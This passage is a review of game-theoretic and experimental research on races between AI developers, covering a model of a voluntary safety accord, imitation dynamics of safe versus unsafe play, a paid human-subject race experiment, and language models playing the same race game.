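When one lab falls back, its rivals may even speed up. Their chance of winning the prize rises, which gives them more to lose in a catastrophe but also puts the prize within easier reach. For small changes, Gan finds that rivals slow down only if Π/B, the value of the prize relative to a lab's ordinary business, is greater than n(n − 2), where n is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times the ordinary business, and with five, more than 15 times. So rivals are less likely to match one lab's promise when there are many of them, which is a reason to limit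 the number of labs even if each is careful.

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, use an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties or limit on speed.

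Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. This follows directly from how the model represents the accord. In practice, an auditor might delay the release of a dangerous system, which would affect speed. Gan says the model does not measure how well audits and oversight work.

The accord could still reduce risk by making companies put more effort into safety. If all three labs raised their safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, a larger reduction than one lab would achieve by almost stopping its research. The risk would fall further if the labs did not respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, the most they could then choose. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%. The accord does not ask for a safety share of 25%, so these figures show what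 greater effort might achieve and are not a forecast of the accord's effect.

A common rule would have to satisfy competition law, since it would be an agreement between rivals to hold back a product. Gan thinks the law can distinguish limits on research speed from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim an exemption would be harmless. The rule would also need enforcement, because a lab that secretly broke it would still improve its odds of winning the race.

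Gan acknowledges other limits of the model. Each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so it cannot respond when a rival pulls ahead. The model leaves out income from customers during the takeoff, as well as benefits and losses to anyone outside the labs. Gan checked the equilibria numerically but did not prove that there are no others. The size of the gap between racing and a common rule therefore depends on one particular scenario, but the reasons for the gap require only that a lab bears part of the danger it creates and gains from arriving before its rivals.

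## 2019 to 2026: imitating players and human subjects

In the models so far, teams work out which choice serves them best. Real organisations often do something simpler, such as copying whatever seems to work for others. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied a race between players who copy each other in this way. In 2024 and 2025, people played a version of this race for money.

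### When unsafe play spreads

Two players race to finish first, each choosing Safe or Unsafe in every round. An Unsafe player saves the cost of precautions and advances f times as fast as a Safe one. The first to finish wins a large prize, and players who tie share it. A player who always chooses Unsafe has a probability p of losing everything to a setback, and one who chooses it half the time runs half that risk. Each round also pays a small income, but an Unsafe player caught skipping precautions earns nothing that round.

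The players belong to a population of 100 and race each other in pairs. From time to time, one player compares its earnings with another's and may copy the other's strategy. Copying is more likely the more the other player earns. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random.

In a short race, almost all earnings come from the final prize. The table shows average earnings per round for f = 1.5, scaled so that a Safe player who wins the whole prize earns 1. Unsafe players finish sooner, so any prize they win is spread over fewer rounds.

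| Setback probability (p) | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0 | Safe |

Unsafe play harms the players as a group if two Unsafe players earn less than two Safe ones. This happens when (1 − p)f/2 is less than 1/2, or

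p > 1 − 1/f.

Unsafe play spreads if it earns more than Safe play in a population that is half Safe and half Unsafe. This happens when (1 − p)(f + f/2) is greater than 1/2, or

p < 1 − 1/(3f).

With f = 1.5, the two boundaries are 33% and 78%. Between them, imitation leads players to an outcome that is worse for all of them. So the 2013 conclusion that competition can push teams into risks that harm everyone doesn't depend on teams calculating an equilibrium.

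Imitation can lead to worse outcomes than calculation. At p = 70%, the best reply to a Safe rival is to be Safe, since this earns 0.50 instead of 0.45. Universal safety and universal carelessness are then both Nash equilibria. Players who could reason and talk might settle on universal safety. But in an evenly split population, Safe players earn 0.25 on average and Unsafe players earn 0.34, so imitators copy the Unsafe ones.

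Adding players to each race raises the upper boundary, because a single Unsafe player can beat all the Safe ones. Extending the calculation above to five players gives a boundary of 94%.

Han and colleagues advise against regulation when p is below the lower boundary, because the players are then better off taking risks. They also find that in very long races, where income from each round matters more than the prize, players can be so careful that they earn less. Both conclusions are based only on the players' earnings. In short races, the boundaries stay the same if a disaster also hits the other racers, but harm to outsiders would be a further reason for caution.

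#### Unequal numbers of rivals

In the basic model, any player can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the players on networks, so that each races only its neighbours. The results hardly change on a grid where every player has four neighbours. But if a few players have many rivals and most have only a few, Unsafe play becomes less common at almost all levels of speed and risk. The effect is stronger when a player's rivals also tend to compete with each other.

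Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could concentrate on a few well-connected players and influence the rest through them. This may suit a large industry with many small firms, but it helps less with a handful of leading laboratories that all compete with one another, because none is better connected than the others.

### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) between June 2024 and July 2025. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 471, 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Their average age was 28.5, and 44% were South African.

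Each person played a company racing against one other company for "technological supremacy". The rules were as follows:

- A Safe choice moves a player forward 1 step, and an Unsafe choice moves it 1.5 steps.
- In each round, both players earn 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 points if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- From round 5 onwards, each round has a 20% chance of being the last. The races lasted 9.6 rounds on average.
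- The player with more steps at the end wins 100 points. If they tie, each gets 50.
- A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback and lose all its points from the race. The probability is its share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A loser keeps its points.

For example, a winner in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of a setback. Each player could see the other's previous choice, progress and accumulated risk.

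A hundred points were worth £2. Everyone who finished also received a fixed £2. The total bonus, which included winnings from a separate gamble used to measure attitudes to risk, was capped at £5.

In a nine-round race, two players get 59 points each if both always choose Safe, and 68 each if both always choose Unsafe and avoid a setback. Always choosing Unsafe therefore leaves both worse off on average when the maximum risk is above about 13%. But a player who chooses Unsafe one more time than its rival wins the whole prize.

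| Maximum setback risk | People | Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. They also expected attitudes to risk in the gamble to predict Unsafe choices in the race, but found no clear relationship.

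The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. Its higher rate is only just statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.049 against each of the other groups), and is not significant in an analysis that accounts for people's backgrounds and for the influence of paired players on each other. The groups differed in background, as 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

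### Rivals' choices and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the data. They chose these analyses after their predictions had failed, so the results are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

The next table shows how three factors change the odds that a player chooses Unsafe. The confidence intervals follow from the published estimates and standard errors.

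| Factor | Odds multiplied by | 95% confidence interval | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 1.83 | 1.26 to 2.67 | 65% |
| Player is one step further behind | 1.34 | 1.00 to 1.80 | 57% |
| Player chose Unsafe in round 1 | 1.24 | 0.99 to 1.56 | 55% |

The first row applies to a player who chose Safe in the last round, and the second to cases where both players did. Together, the factors in the analysis explain only a small part of the variation in people's choices.

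The rival's last choice has the clearest effect. In a simpler analysis that doesn't separate players by their own last choice, an Unsafe choice by the rival multiplies the odds that the player chooses Unsafe next by 2.30 (1.82 to 2.91). In the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, the figure is only 1.33 (0.99 to 1.77). That analysis allows for some pairs being more careless than others throughout the race. In a careless pair, Unsafe choices often follow Unsafe choices even if neither player is reacting to the other. The adjustment may also hide some real influence, since copying is one way for a pair to become careless.

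The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is clear only after both players have chosen Safe, and even then the interval barely excludes no effect. After both have chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is in the opposite direction, with each step behind multiplying the odds by 0.81. Position has no clear effect when all these situations are analyzed together.

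People get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the players in the lead tend to be the ones who like to take risks. This could hide an effect of falling behind. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

Fernández Domingos and Han think players who are behind choose Unsafe because they fear losing. But some may have chosen it because they had given up on winning. Under the rules, a player who expects to lose anyway has no setback to fear, and Unsafe earns 1.4 more points per round whatever the rival does.

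#### Fitting the imitation model

Fernández Domingos and Han also adapted the imitation model to their experiment. They added a fourth strategy, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last choice. Pham and colleagues report that, with strong imitation, the model predicts Unsafe rates of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three levels of risk, much more extreme than the observed rates.

The model fits better when imitation is so weak that a player copies someone 50 points richer only 62% of the time. At that strength it reproduces the general pattern, but this gives the model only limited support because Fernández Domingos and Han chose the strength to match the data.

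### Comparison with the 2013 model

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that real teams might approach an equilibrium by gradually cutting safety in response to each other. The experiment gives this some support, since people were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had done so. However, they still chose Safe about 42% of the time.

In the 2013 model with public information, the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows. People who were further ahead also chose Unsafe less often, at least after both players had chosen Safe. The 2013 laggard also becomes more careful as the gap widens, unless e = 1, but people who were further behind became less careful after both players had chosen Safe. In this respect they were more like the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, which gambles because it will otherwise lose.

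The experiment doesn't directly test whether close races are the most dangerous. The analysis fits a straight line from players far behind to players far ahead. If Unsafe play were most common when players were level and declined equally as they fell behind or pulled ahead, the line would be flat. A better test would compare how often both players choose Unsafe in close races and in uneven ones.

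Players in the experiment are also equally capable, which corresponds to µ = 0 in the 2013 model. At that value, any enmity leads to certain disaster. The people were more careful than that, but this doesn't refute the model, because the experiment treats losers differently. A disaster in the 2013 model leaves every team with nothing, whereas a setback in the experiment hurts only the player who suffers it, so a player can escape the risk by losing. If two players in the 90% group choose Unsafe in each of nine rounds, each expects 6.8 points. If one of them chooses Safe once, that player loses the race but keeps 16.6 points.

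The experiment leaves several parts of the 2013 model untested:

- **Enmity.** The gap between winning and losing was the same in every group. Paying losers part of the prize would be a way to lower e.
- **The number of teams.** Every race had two players.
- **Hidden capabilities.** Players could always see their rival's progress. Comparing public with private information would require another group that could not.
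- **Shared disaster.** No player's carelessness could hurt anyone else.

The small stakes also limit what the experiment can show about real developers. People who might lose a few pounds chose Unsafe 58% of the time, but that doesn't indicate how often an AI company would skip a precaution that might save lives. Companies also have safety staff, regulators and reputations, and more than two minutes to make each decision. The results are better evidence that a rival's carelessness can encourage carelessness, even between anonymous strangers with no history of hostility and a prize of only £2. It is unknown whether the response would be stronger or weaker with much more at stake.

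### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had AI language models play the same game, with each model racing against copies of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Individual people varied widely, while most models kept to a narrow range of behaviour. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never did when it was high, much as two players would to maximise their joint earnings.

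It is unclear how well the models understood the game. In tests by Pham and colleagues, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Instructing a model to be very risk-seeking instead of very cautious raised its Unsafe rate by between 50 and 98 percentage points. The models' choices may therefore reflect the wording of the instructions more than the incentives of the race.

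Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which comes closer to testing the effect of the number of teams.

| | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play does not rise steadily with the number of players, and it differs much more between the two models than between any two group sizes. Each figure comes from only 30 races, and adding players also changes the earnings in each round, so Pham and colleagues do not attribute the differences between group sizes to the number of players alone.

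They also designed two versions of instructions that come close to varying enmity. In one, a company's head believes that rivals do better through mutual restraint. In the other, the head believes that rivals can gain only at each other's expense. They do not report how the models behaved under either version.
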